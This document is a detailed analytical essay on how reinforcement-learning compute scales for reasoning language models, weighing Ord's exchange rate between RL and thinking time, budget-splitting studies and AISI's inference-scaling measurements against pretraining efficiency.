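| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 8,000 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 16,000 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 32,000 | 0.576 | 0.667 |

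One doubling of compute beyond the fitted range, the straight line and the curve with a ceiling of 0.6 differ by 1.3 points, which is less than the error margin in Khatri and colleagues' study. Three doublings beyond it, they differ by nine points, and the line has passed the ceiling. A short extension of a run therefore can't show which formula is right. Neither can a straight stretch on a company's chart, such as OpenAI's for o1, because a ceiling could lie just beyond the chart's edge.

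In the real extension, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off. The sigmoid predicted the second model's average score better than the line, which overestimated it by a growing margin. Both formulas predicted scores well on mathematics tests but less well on coding and planning, where scores moved erratically. Cheng, Huang and colleagues note that Meta reported a straight-line rise for its model Muse Spark, but that result concerns scores during training.

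Cheng, Huang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why both formulas fit. They assume that a model answers in two stages, picking a strategy and then carrying it out, and that RL gradually makes it pick strategies that work. If the model has stopped getting better at carrying out strategies, both formulas approximate the growth in the score over a limited range. They calculate that the error stays below 1% as long as the probability of picking a valid strategy changes by no more than 30 percentage points. The derivation assumes a single training problem, so it is better at explaining why the formulas fit over a limited range than at predicting any particular run.

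Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, also found a straight line, over a much wider range, but they did not train language models. Their agents were small image-processing networks that learned two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, from scratch. They compared agents by Elo, the chess rating system. They ran every agent on the same levels and counted the agent with the higher score on each level as the winner.

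Elo rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and by about 224 in Craftax. On the usual chess scale, an agent with ten times its opponent's compute would win about 80% of the time. The researchers checked their formulas at ten times the compute they had fitted, then used them to plan a Craftax run at a hundred times the fitted compute, which set a record for the game.

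Two features of Zheng and colleagues' design favour a steady rise. Elo has no maximum, whereas a pass rate can't go above 100%. They also multiplied the network's size by about 2.7 for each tenfold increase in compute, while Khatri and colleagues kept each model's size fixed along a curve. Even so, the best network size in Craftax did not grow smoothly at the smallest budgets, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every RL task. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the compute estimated for R1-Zero. The study is a reason to doubt that RL always hits a low ceiling, but it gives little evidence of where a language model's ceiling would be.

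### Dividing a fixed RL budget

How much a developer gains from extra compute also depends on how it spends that compute. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips and three language models of 4 billion to 8 billion weights. They measured a budget by the number of attempts it pays for:

attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

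A developer with enough compute for 1,048,576 attempts, using 32 problems per step, can train for 2,048 steps with 16 attempts per problem or 64 steps with 512. The second option updates the weights less often but bases each update on much better information about what works.

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget, up to a point. Using few attempts per problem gave fast early gains that levelled off sooner, while using many gave slower gains at first but kept improving performance. On problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, the best number at large budgets was 512, and raising it to 2,048 gave no further improvement. The best number was smaller on problems the starting model almost never solved, because many of the extra attempts went to problems that still produced no successes to learn from.

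On the easier set, large groups made the model more reliable, so it more often solved a problem on all four tries. On the hard set, they helped it find a first correct solution. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also found that training on one problem can undo progress on another, and that more attempts per problem spread the improvement more evenly.

A developer that gets ten times the compute and only trains for longer will see lower returns than one that also increases the attempts per problem. Some of the flattening in a single run comes from settings that suit a smaller budget. Khatri and colleagues found that their curves barely changed when they varied attempts per problem, which seems to contradict this. But they tried only 8 to 32 attempts, and they cut the number of problems to keep the batch size constant. Cheng, Xie and colleagues tried 8 to 2,048 attempts per problem, with batches of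 up to 65,536 attempts, so a difference had far more room to appear.

Re-tuning the number of attempts per problem doesn't remove the ceiling. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that the best number must eventually stop rising if the starting model and the problems stay the same. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best number at large budgets fell from 512 to 256, and using 512 led to overfitting.

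In their experiments, the number of problems per step had only a small effect within a moderate range. They therefore recommend choosing the number of attempts per problem based on the budget, using the fewest problems per step that keep training stable, and putting the rest of the budget into more steps. The trend held for all three models, but the best values differed, so a developer can't simply copy the number 512.

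Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the compute budget among generating attempts, updating weights and scoring. They used Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights and a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When simple rules scored the attempts, the 3B model reached its highest training score with about 72% of FLOP going to weight updates. When a second language model scored the working step by step, the best share was 44 to 45%, partly because the scoring model used some of the budget.

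These shares look very different from ScaleRL's, where 64 of 80 GPUs generated text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when they generate text. Wilhelm and Kao also used only two attempts per problem and capped each at 2,048 tokens, so their runs generated little text.

The best split also changed with the test. On final answers to 500 problems from two standard mathematics tests, the runs with the most updates usually did best, but a model that judged the quality of the reasoning scored a middle setting highest. The best results under the five scoring methods all lay between 69.8% and 71.4%, and with 500 problems, chance alone shifts an accuracy of 70% by about two points. Wilhelm and Kao tried using small pilot runs to find good splits. The pilots showed whether a setup needed many updates or fewer, but the splits chosen this way did not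 beat their existing baseline in new runs.

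## How much of the gain comes from letting the model think longer?

A model's score also depends on inference compute, the computation it uses to answer after training. Reasoning models use more of it when they write a longer chain of thought. RL trains a model to make good use of a long chain of thought, so RL compute and inference compute tend to rise together, and a benchmark score alone can't show how much each contributed. Unlike RL, which developers pay for once, longer thinking costs money each time the model is used.

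### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's o1 announcement included two charts of AIME accuracy, one against training compute and one against test-time compute, both on logarithmic axes. In the caption, OpenAI says only that performance improves smoothly with both kinds of compute. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025).

Both charts cover roughly a hundredfold range of compute. OpenAI's original charts had no numbers on the compute axes, but a version it published in 2025 has relative numbers that confirm the range. Over that range, more thinking raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raises it from about 33% to 66%, so the RL line is about half as steep.

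On a logarithmic axis, the line for RL compute has half the slope of the line for inference compute, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, so it should take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Ten times as much RL compute gives about the same gain as three times as much thinking, because two threefold increases multiply to about ten.

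Ord checked the RL slope against the chart OpenAI showed when it presented o3, which covers a further tenfold increase in RL and uses another version of AIME:

| OpenAI chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more thinking | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, more RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, more RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

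The two RL rows agree well, but the factor of 10,000 is very sensitive to the slope, which Ord had to read off a few dots. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes 10,000 times more RL. At 16.5 points it takes about 4,300 times more, and at 20 points only 1,000. The charts allow only a rough estimate of several thousand times.

Some of the gain in the RL chart may also come from longer thinking. R1-Zero's responses grew longer during RL, and o1's may have too. If so, the rise from 33% to 66% overstates the effect of RL by itself. Comparing models that use the same number of tokens avoids this problem.

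### Comparisons at equal length

OpenAI has published charts that plot the scores of o1 and o3 against the number of tokens they used. Ord found that o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much RL compute, so this is almost exactly what the exchange rate predicts. This comparison is a better check than the o3 training chart because it doesn't depend on reading another RL slope. However, o3 may have benefited from improvements other than more RL, in which case the extra RL alone cut token use by less than a factor of three.

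One such improvement could be better pretraining, but there is some evidence against it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published the company's measurements of perplexity, which is how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If that is right, most of OpenAI's progress from o1 to GPT-5 came after pretraining. But OpenAI admits that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text, and Ord suspects that the lack of change is an artefact of the measurement.

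Ord found another threefold saving between o3 and GPT-5, on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. He notes that this would match the exchange rate if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. OpenAI hasn't published that figure, so the comparison can't test the rate.

Ord also looked at how much longer thinking contributed when Anthropic first moved to a reasoning model. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic built the first from the second. On a chart of accuracy against tokens, the reasoning model's results form a straight line, and the older model sits slightly below it. That vertical gap is what training added at equal length, and the rest of the gain came from answers about 30 times as long. On a mock version of AIME, Ord estimated that training added 4 points and longer answers added 45.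 On GPQA Diamond, the split was more even, at 9 and 15.

Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had attributed about half the gain to training and half to thinking. It measured the effect of training as the improvement that remained with the newer model's extended thinking switched off. But even then the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one, so some of that improvement came from longer answers. Extended thinking made the output another 10 to 20 times longer. Epoch AI's split would differ somewhat from Ord's anyway, because Epoch AI expressed the gains as equivalent amounts of pretraining compute, while Ord counted benchmark points.

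Ord's method is better for estimating cost, since it compares the models at the same answer length. But it doesn't show that RL was unimportant, because the older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times more tokens. The 45-point gain required both the training and the longer answers. Both analyses rest on a single pair of models and a guess about how Anthropic made the newer one.

### Would better algorithms change the exchange rate?

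Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreed with Ord that, for tasks a model can already solve, extra thinking often uses compute more efficiently than extra RL. It doubted the 10,000 figure because the compute axes had no numbers, there were few data points, and the slopes might depend on details that outsiders can't see. The version of the o1 charts with relative numbers resolves the first objection, but the other two still hold.

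Epoch AI also objects that a better algorithm can make the RL line steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's line was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, the standard method DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was still a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI expects that developers have since made RL much more efficient, largely through better and more varied tasks, but it has no newer curve from a leading laboratory to show this.

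But ScaleRL's own curve soon flattens. If its longest run started from a pass rate of 25%, the tenfold increase in training compute around the curve's midpoint added about 30 points, which is as steep as o1's thinking line, but the next tenfold increase would add only about 5. Ord thinks the straight lines on OpenAI's charts are the middle of longer S-shaped curves, so his exchange rate shouldn't hold near the top of either curve.

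The exchange rate is also a ratio, so a better recipe may hardly change it. A recipe that makes the model learn faster from RL may also make it use its thinking time better, which would make both lines steeper. Epoch AI's objection is a good reason not to treat 10,000 as a constant, but there is no public evidence that the present figure is much lower.

### Problems that no amount of thinking solves

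An exchange rate between RL and thinking time assumes that enough thinking could match the effect of more RL. Epoch AI points out that RL also lets models do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of thinking, including many of the long tasks in the evaluation organisation METR's tests. METR (2026) also found some evidence that new models typically reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any expense.

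The most detailed evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers gave models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. On five of their seven benchmarks, they tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had ten attempts at each task and could keep working after submitting an answer. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right. When the record of an attempt became too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier parts with a summary.

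The table shows how much scores rose between the usual budget and the largest one tested. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
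| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

All of these slopes are far below the 30 points per tenfold increase in Ord's reading of o1. The comparison is loose, because McFadyen and colleagues counted the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, and they started from budgets that were already large. But Ord's figure is for a favourable case. He says that some combinations of model and benchmark level off early or rise more slowly, and this seems to be true of medical questions.

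The gains in the table may be too high. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model couldn't tell which one. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when it wasn't. The FrontierMath result is based on 12 problems and is uncertain by 11 points either way.

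McFadyen and colleagues then broke down how newer models had improved. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which included a set of cybersecurity challenges. They also solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They needed fewer output tokens on four benchmarks, but showed no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

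This makes it hard to describe a better model simply as one that needs a third of the tokens. If the older model never solves a problem, giving it more tokens can't substitute for the newer model's training. A controlled experiment on simpler problems had a similar result. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The typical length of list the models could add up rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. The larger models didn't use systematically fewer tokens on the problems they solved.

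Neither study isolates the effect of RL. Laber and colleagues varied model size, and the newer models in the AISI study differ from the older ones in every stage of training. Part of the newer models' improvement may come from pretraining, since one of them is GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's perplexity measurements began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

That renewed improvement also counts against Ord's conclusion that longer thinking is the only form of compute scaling left. So does *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It reports that gains from thinking levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period of model releases it examined. It also reports that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, so reaching the best scores still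 takes both more training compute and longer thinking.

### Thinking for longer than in training

RL may also limit how much thinking is useful. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought in November 2026, Tillman distinguishes two kinds of model. Some improve with more thinking only up to the most compute they used on any one task during training. If a developer trained such a model with at most 100,000 tokens per attempt, letting it write a million would not help. Other models keep improving well past that amount, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

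Tillman sets the limit, N, at the point where 99% of training compute went to tasks that used N or less, so that a single unusually long attempt in training doesn't change which group a model falls into. He then describes a model's behaviour beyond N by the multiple of N at which scores stop rising and by the slope, which compares the actual gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier trend predicts.

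Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50 there, and its score had been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. On that trend, it would score 60 at a million tokens. If it scores 55 instead, its slope is 0.5, because it made half of the predicted gain. If its score stops rising at 2 million tokens, it levels off at 20 times N.

Tillman places o1 and R1 in the group of models that don't benefit from thinking for longer than they did in training. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's attempts at about 65,000 tokens in training, so by this account letting it think for longer afterward would have gained almost nothing. The developer of such a model has to train it on longer attempts before longer thinking helps, which makes RL more expensive. The chart of o1's accuracy against test-time compute would then show only the benefits of thinking at lengths that OpenAI had already paid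 to train on.

With compute extrapolation, a developer can gain more from longer thinking without training on longer attempts. Tillman believes laboratories began to master this only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can easily check its progress, as in mathematics or cybersecurity.

The AISI results fit this pattern but don't prove it. All ten models tested on AISI's cybersecurity challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Developers probably didn't routinely train on attempts of 50 million tokens, but outsiders can't check because laboratories don't publish how much compute they use per task in training.

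### Paying at every use

Much of the performance that RL adds comes from longer thinking, which the developer has to pay for each time someone uses the model. The training cost per answer falls as more people use the model, but the cost of thinking doesn't. Suppose a model without RL answers in 1,000 tokens and the reasoning model trained from it needs 30,000. If a million people ask a question, the developer has to generate 30 billion tokens instead of 1 billion, even if the RL added only 1% to the cost of training. If a developer already spends more on running its models than on training them, as Ord believes the leading ones do, multiplying the running cost by 30 adds far more to its spending than a somewhat larger training bill. A country short of chips would face the same increase for all of its users.

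The exchange rate also shows when more RL is worth buying to reduce this cost. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in RL, from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, raises total training compute by about a tenth. The model then needs only a third of the tokens for the same score, which is a very good deal for a company with many users. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5 for the same saving.

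Epoch AI argues that the cost of use starts high but then falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by about a factor of three in eight months, which is roughly a factor of five a year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

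The cost is falling because chips do more computation per dollar, software generates tokens more efficiently, and developers train models to reason more briefly or train small models on the outputs of large ones. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because a model below a certain size probably can't be generally capable, however well it is trained. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the real one.

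Chip rental prices have recently risen, which slows the fall in cost but doesn't come close to cancelling it if Epoch AI's rate is even roughly right. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that short-term prices had risen by more than 40% since February 2026, and that large, secure blocks of chips cost about twice the short-term price.

Falling costs help buyers who want last year's leading performance more than they help developers who want the best performance available now, which usually requires the newest model and a lot of thinking. Epoch AI and Ord are therefore each partly right, but about different buyers.

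But a large bill may only mean that the model is doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) proposes comparing the cost of a model's work with what a person would charge for the same task. If a task twice as long takes twice as many tokens, both costs double and the model remains just as competitive. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models taking on longer tasks at a similar share of human cost. It illustrates the argument with invented data, so this is a conjecture.

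AISI's measurements are less reassuring. The institute compared the number of tokens models needed with the time human experts took on 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, a one-minute task took thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a one-week task billions. Tokens grew about 1,000-fold at each step, while human time grew 60-fold from a minute to an hour and 40-fold from an hour to a 40-hour week. These figures are very rough, and many of the tokens in a long task are probably the model rereading its earlier work, which is cheaper than writing. Unless rereading is far cheaper, though, the model's cost advantage over a person shrinks as tasks get longer.

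## Is reinforcement-learning compute far less efficient than pretraining compute?

Ord thinks RL compute is far less efficient. He estimates that a developer would have to increase it about a million times to match the improvement from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, which is roughly the increase between successive OpenAI models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. He has made two arguments that RL is inefficient. The information argument is based on how much a model can learn from each token it processes, and the slope argument is based on how fast scores rise as each kind of compute grows. The million-fold figure comes entirely from the slope argument. Ord also says the figure fits the information argument, but that claim is more doubtful.

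### Bits per token

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with pretraining using bits of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and less when the answer is easy to guess.

In pretraining, the model is shown the correct next token every time. If all of about 100,000 possible tokens were equally likely, each answer would provide about 16 bits of information. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can use the preceding text to predict the next token fairly well, and Ord puts the remaining information at about 3 bits. As a check, he takes GPT-4 to have about 10¹² weights and 10¹³ tokens of training text, which gives about 3 bits of storage per token. The check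 is loose, because OpenAI has published neither number and a model need not fill its storage.

In RL, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it passed. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, one bit per attempt is 0.0001 bits per token, so pretraining supplies 30,000 times as much information per token. One bit is also the most that a pass-or-fail mark can carry. A model that succeeds with probability p learns on average

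−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per attempt. This equals 1 when p is one half and falls towards zero when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Pretraining's advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 30,000 times |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.47 | 64,000 times |
| 10,000 | 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 370,000 times |
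| 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 3,000,000 times |

Ord includes the million-token case because developers are training on longer tasks. METR gave o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read, and Ord guesses that about a million of those were output.

DeepSeek's figures allow the same comparison for a real run. Its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. The pass-or-fail marks on R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Per GPU-hour, that is about 16 million bits for pretraining and at most 53 for RL, a ratio of about 300,000. Yet the RL run raised AIME accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% with 3.75% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, and using those GPU-hours for more pretraining would hardly have changed the score.

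So bits per token can't directly measure how much a model improves, as Ord acknowledges. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. A developer could also give partial credit, which would carry more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Some information is also more useful than other information, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a careless internet comment is not.

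### Why a few bits can go a long way

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) develops that last point into a fuller objection. A pretraining update pushes the model towards predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with solving any particular problem, whereas an RL update pushes it only towards success. On this view, pretraining also provides the bits that matter for mathematics, but the rest drown them out. The post, which describes itself as speculative, points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning provides a correction at every token. If the number of bits were what mattered, fine-tuning should work much better than RL.

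Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change to a model could capture what it learns from RL. They froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a correction built from those weights and some fixed random numbers. They then ran RL on 8,523 hard mathematics problems, adjusting only a handful of multipliers on that correction.

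| Numbers trained | Average score on six mathematics tests | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | |
| 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 100% |

Morris and colleagues explain the result much as the blog post does. In RL, the features that help an attempt succeed correlate with high scores, while the effects of other features average out over many attempts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on a good solution that doesn't mark which parts matter, so it has to store the wording along with the method. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, RL with 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) reached 91% and fine-tuning reached 83%. This comparison is less reliable than the table because the paper gives the untrained model's GSM8K score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another.

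Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports a similar finding in *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA matched full training in RL even with very few added weights, as the company had expected from information arguments like Ord's.

These experiments show that RL can get a lot out of very little information, but they also suggest that 26 bytes were enough only because the model already had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The blog post also says that RL works on tasks that are only a few bits away from what the base model can do, and that it couldn't teach a model language from scratch. Older RL systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play because they had to learn everything from the score. Developers now often continue pretraining on material that resembles the target tasks, so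 that RL starts from a model that sometimes succeeds.

However, RL can help even without pretraining on internet text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to tell whether a string of 50 zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Next-token prediction followed by RL did better than next-token prediction alone. This is a toy problem, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

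Ord thinks RL succeeds despite its shortage of information because the shortage limits how many skills improve more than how much each one improves. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers didn't specifically target, so a gain on one test used to predict gains on others, whereas RL improves the skills a developer trains. For example, the Google-owned AI laboratory DeepMind built a program that played Go better than any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. The blog post also describes RL's gains as uneven. Ord's explanation fits the experiments by Tan and colleagues too, in which RL on mathematics hardly improved coding or science scores. I would therefore expect the bit count to be a better guide to the compute needed to improve a model across the board than to the compute needed to improve it at one chosen task.

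### The million-fold estimate

The slope argument has three steps:

1. One GPT generation took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. Letting a model think about 1,000 times longer gives the same improvement as 100 times more pretraining.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does for the same gain, as Ord reads OpenAI's o1 and o3 charts. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, so RL needs six, or a factor of 1,000,000.

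Ord calculates that, starting from the Grok 4 training run, this would mean replacing every GPU in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

For the second step, Ord cites two sources, neither of which measured a reasoning model. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small programs to play the board game Hex using AlphaZero, a method that learns through self-play and searches possible moves before choosing one. Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search during play. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would replace 15 × 15 = 225 times more search, well short of 1,000.

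Jones's training compute was RL compute, because AlphaZero has no pretraining stage. The Hex result therefore compares RL with thinking, as Ord does in his third step. Ten times more RL was worth 15 times more thinking in Hex, but only three times more in Ord's reading of o1. The two aren't strictly comparable, since AlphaZero learns from its search at every move rather than from a single grade at the end. Still, the Hex result is odd evidence for an argument that concludes RL is the weakest kind of scaling.

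Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several techniques, including tree search in Hex, building partly on Jones's work. They expected that on tasks with sequential reasoning, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute could cut training compute by a factor of about 100. Ord uses the 1,000 figure. The paper gives no figure for chain of thought, which reasoning models rely on. Its Hex results also show that the trade-off between training and search changes with skill. For weak players, 10 times more training was worth about 40 times more search, while for strong players it took 40 times more training to replace about 13 times more search.

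MIRI has since tested this trade-off on language models. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP that used 111,300. MIRI describes the difference in tokens as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a 14-fold difference is about 1.2. The comparison covers one benchmark and pools models that differ in much besides compute, but it is the only one of the three that uses reasoning models.

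Putting each of these rates through Ord's third step gives a wide range:

| Rate used in the second step | Thinking that equals 100 times more pretraining | RL that equals 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, low end | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| MIRI, from its token counts | 210 times | 43,000 times |
| Jones | 225 times | 51,000 times |
| MIRI, as stated | 630 times | 400,000 times |
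| Villalobos and Atkinson, high end (Ord's choice) | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The third step adds more uncertainty. If the RL line on OpenAI's charts rose by 20 points per tenfold increase instead of 15, Jones's rate would give about 3,400 times rather than 51,000. Epoch AI objects that a better algorithm can more than double the slope. Ord replies in effect that other leading laboratories can't be scaling much better than OpenAI, because their models are about as good. But two companies can reach similar scores with different slopes if one spends more or starts from a better base model.

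The chain also treats all three kinds of scaling as interchangeable over a very long range. But an older model cannot solve some problems however long it thinks, and OpenAI's charts cover only a ten-thousandfold range of RL compute. The millionfold figure is therefore best read as the pessimistic end of a range that starts in the thousands. No developer can multiply its total training compute by even several thousand any time soon, so RL alone cannot deliver a whole GPT generation with today's recipes.

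### Does inefficiency flatten the curve or only shift it?

Ord wrote that the million-fold figure fits RL's shortage of information. The best objection is that a constant shortage would not affect the slope. If RL always got a ten-thousandth as much out of each unit of compute as pretraining, it would need 10,000 times as much compute to reach any given point, but its curve would rise just as steeply on a logarithmic compute scale. In the terms used earlier for recipes A and B, RL would have a worse level and the same slope. The slope would be lower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

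Ord accepted the point in an online discussion of his paper, calling the link between the two arguments qualitative. He then suggested how the inefficiency could grow. R1-Zero's average response lengthened steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps, or roughly one extra token per step. Each step therefore used more compute than the one before but still produced one mark per attempt.

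If response length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. For example, if responses are one token long at step 1, two at step 2 and so on, each slot in the batch generates about 500,000 tokens in 1,000 steps and about 50 million in 10,000, so ten times the steps takes a hundred times the compute. If performance rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in steps, the same gain then takes a hundredfold increase in compute, and the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if response length stayed constant.

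Lengthening could account for a slope half of pretraining's, but in Ord's figures RL's slope is a third, because RL takes six tenfold increases in compute to do what pretraining does in two. This leaves a factor of 1.5 unexplained.

It also explains less than a factor of two in DeepSeek's run, because responses didn't start at zero length. With responses starting at 500 tokens and growing by one token per step, going from 80 steps to 800 takes about 17 times as many tokens, and going from 800 to 8,000 takes about 50 times as many. The full hundredfold increase applies only once the added length is much larger than the original 500 tokens.

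The calculation also assumes that performance follows the logarithm of the number of steps, which nobody has established for language models, and that responses keep getting longer. A developer can remove the length penalty by limiting responses, but this might also remove some of the benefit, since much of what RL adds comes from longer thinking, and harder tasks need longer attempts anyway.

RL could also become less efficient over time because each mark carries less information as the model passes more of its training problems, as the first table shows, and because the model may overfit to problems it has seen many times. A developer can counter both effects with harder and fresher problems. OpenAI may not have done much of this for o1 and o3, when RL compute was cheap and good problems were scarce, so its charts may show a lower slope than RL can reach. This is a guess, but it is a reason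 to put RL's true slope closer to half of pretraining's than to a third.

### Why the early gains were nearly free

Scaling up RL was worthwhile despite its low slope because developers started with so little RL compute. If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL compute before | RL compute after | Total training compute multiplies by |
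|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 10 times pretraining | 5.5 |
| 10 times pretraining | 100 times pretraining | 9.2 |

The step from o1 to o3 may have resembled the top row of the table. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had grown about a million-fold while no more than doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply that cost by almost a million. DeepSeek's RL for R1-Zero was 3.75% of pretraining, so running ten times as much would have raised the total cost by only about a third.

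The same arithmetic shows roughly how much compute a developer should devote to RL. Suppose the gains from pretraining and RL add together, and each grows linearly with the logarithm of compute. One more GPU-hour is a larger proportional increase for the smaller stage, so the developer should keep moving compute to RL until an extra GPU-hour adds the same gain in either stage. That happens when the ratio of RL to pretraining compute equals the ratio of their slopes. With Ord's slopes, the best ratio is one to three, so RL gets a quarter of the total. If RL's slope is half of pretraining's, RL gets a third.

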